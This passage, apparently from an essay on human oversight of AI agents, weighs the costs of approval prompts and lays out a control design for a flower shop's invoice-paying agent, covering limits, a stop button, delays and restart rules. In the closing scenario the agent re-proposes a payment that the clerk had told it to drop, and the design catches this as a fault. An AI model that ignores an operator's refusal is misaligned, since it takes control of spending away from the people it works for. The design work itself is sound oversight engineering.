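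Whether added friction is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a loss. Suppose the clerk's time costs $20 an hour and sorting out a good payment she wrongly refused costs $5. On Hossain and colleagues' figures, replacing the short description with the consequence summary adds 17 seconds per payment, which costs about 9 cents. It also adds about six wrong refusals per 100 good payments, which costs an average of about 29 cents per payment. In return, she blocks about 31 more of every 100 bad payments. If a bad payment costs $500, the longer prompt pays for itself when more than about one payment in 400 is bad.

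Probably few small shops face that much fraud across all their invoices, so the objection holds for a prompt on every payment. It is much weaker for payments to new or changed accounts, where fraud is more likely and prompts are rare enough to preserve most of the time saved. Wrong refusals account for three-quarters of the cost in this example, so making them cheaper to sort out would help more than making the prompt a few seconds faster.

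### A worked design for an invoice agent

The example here is a flower shop with an owner, a clerk and an outside bookkeeper. The shop's AI agent reads about 40 invoices a week, matches them with orders and prepares the payments. The clerk knows the suppliers but cannot check the agent's technical work. In the table, "tested" means that an experiment with people or simulated agents supports the design choice. "Borrowed" means that another industry or an AI company uses something similar. "Untested" means that only reasoning supports the choice.

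| Part | Choice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | The agent cannot edit saved bank details or pay more than $1,000 a day | Tested in simulation for automatic blocking; the limits themselves are untested |
| When to ask | Only for a new payee, a changed account or an unusual amount, perhaps three times a week | Untested |
| What the prompt shows | The owner's instruction, the payee and amount, the old and new account numbers, and the consequence of approval | Tested, with some uncertainty about the best layout |
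| Refusal | "Find another way" or "drop this payment" | Untested |
| Stop button | One press on the till or a phone cuts off the agent's own bank and mail logins | Borrowed from machinery |
| Half-finished payments | The payment software has ten seconds to finish or cancel, then lists the status of each | Borrowed from machinery |
| Delay | Payments leave the next afternoon | Untested |
| Silence | Routine payments proceed after the delay, and all others wait | Waiting is borrowed from OpenAI's rule for flagged runs; the split is untested |
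| Restart | The owner or bookkeeper checks the doubtful payment by another route, then switches the agent back on | Borrowed from offshore drilling and machinery |
| Feedback | The clerk hears the result within one working day | Borrowed from hospital helplines |
| Protection | Nobody counts halts against her | Borrowed from union agreements |
| Misuse | Only logged-in staff can halt the agent, and the owner can pay urgent bills by hand | Login checks are borrowed from computer security; the rest is untested |
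| Practice | The bookkeeper plants one fake invoice each month, which the software will not pay | Borrowed from security and quality checks |

Approvals would take the clerk less than two minutes a week, at three prompts of about half a minute each. The owner should still try the design for a month with a low daily limit and compare the payments with the bank statement, because some choices are untested, including when to ask for approval and how long to wait.

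On a Tuesday, the agent might prepare a $480 payment to the ribbon supplier, whose invoice gives a new account number. The prompt shows the old number beside the new one. The clerk chooses "drop this payment", but an hour later the agent finds a second copy of the invoice and proposes the payment again. She does not know why, so she presses the stop button. The software cuts off the agent's logins and shows her that six ordinary payments are waiting to go out on Wednesday afternoon. It does not cancel anything that has already left the bank.

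The owner is at a wedding, so the bookkeeper picks up the alert the next morning and rings the supplier on the number from last year's invoice. The supplier has in fact changed banks. The bookkeeper updates the account details and pays all seven invoices by hand before they are due. She also asks the developer's support line to find out why the agent ignored "drop this payment". The clerk gets a message that the new account was genuine and that she found a fault in the agent.
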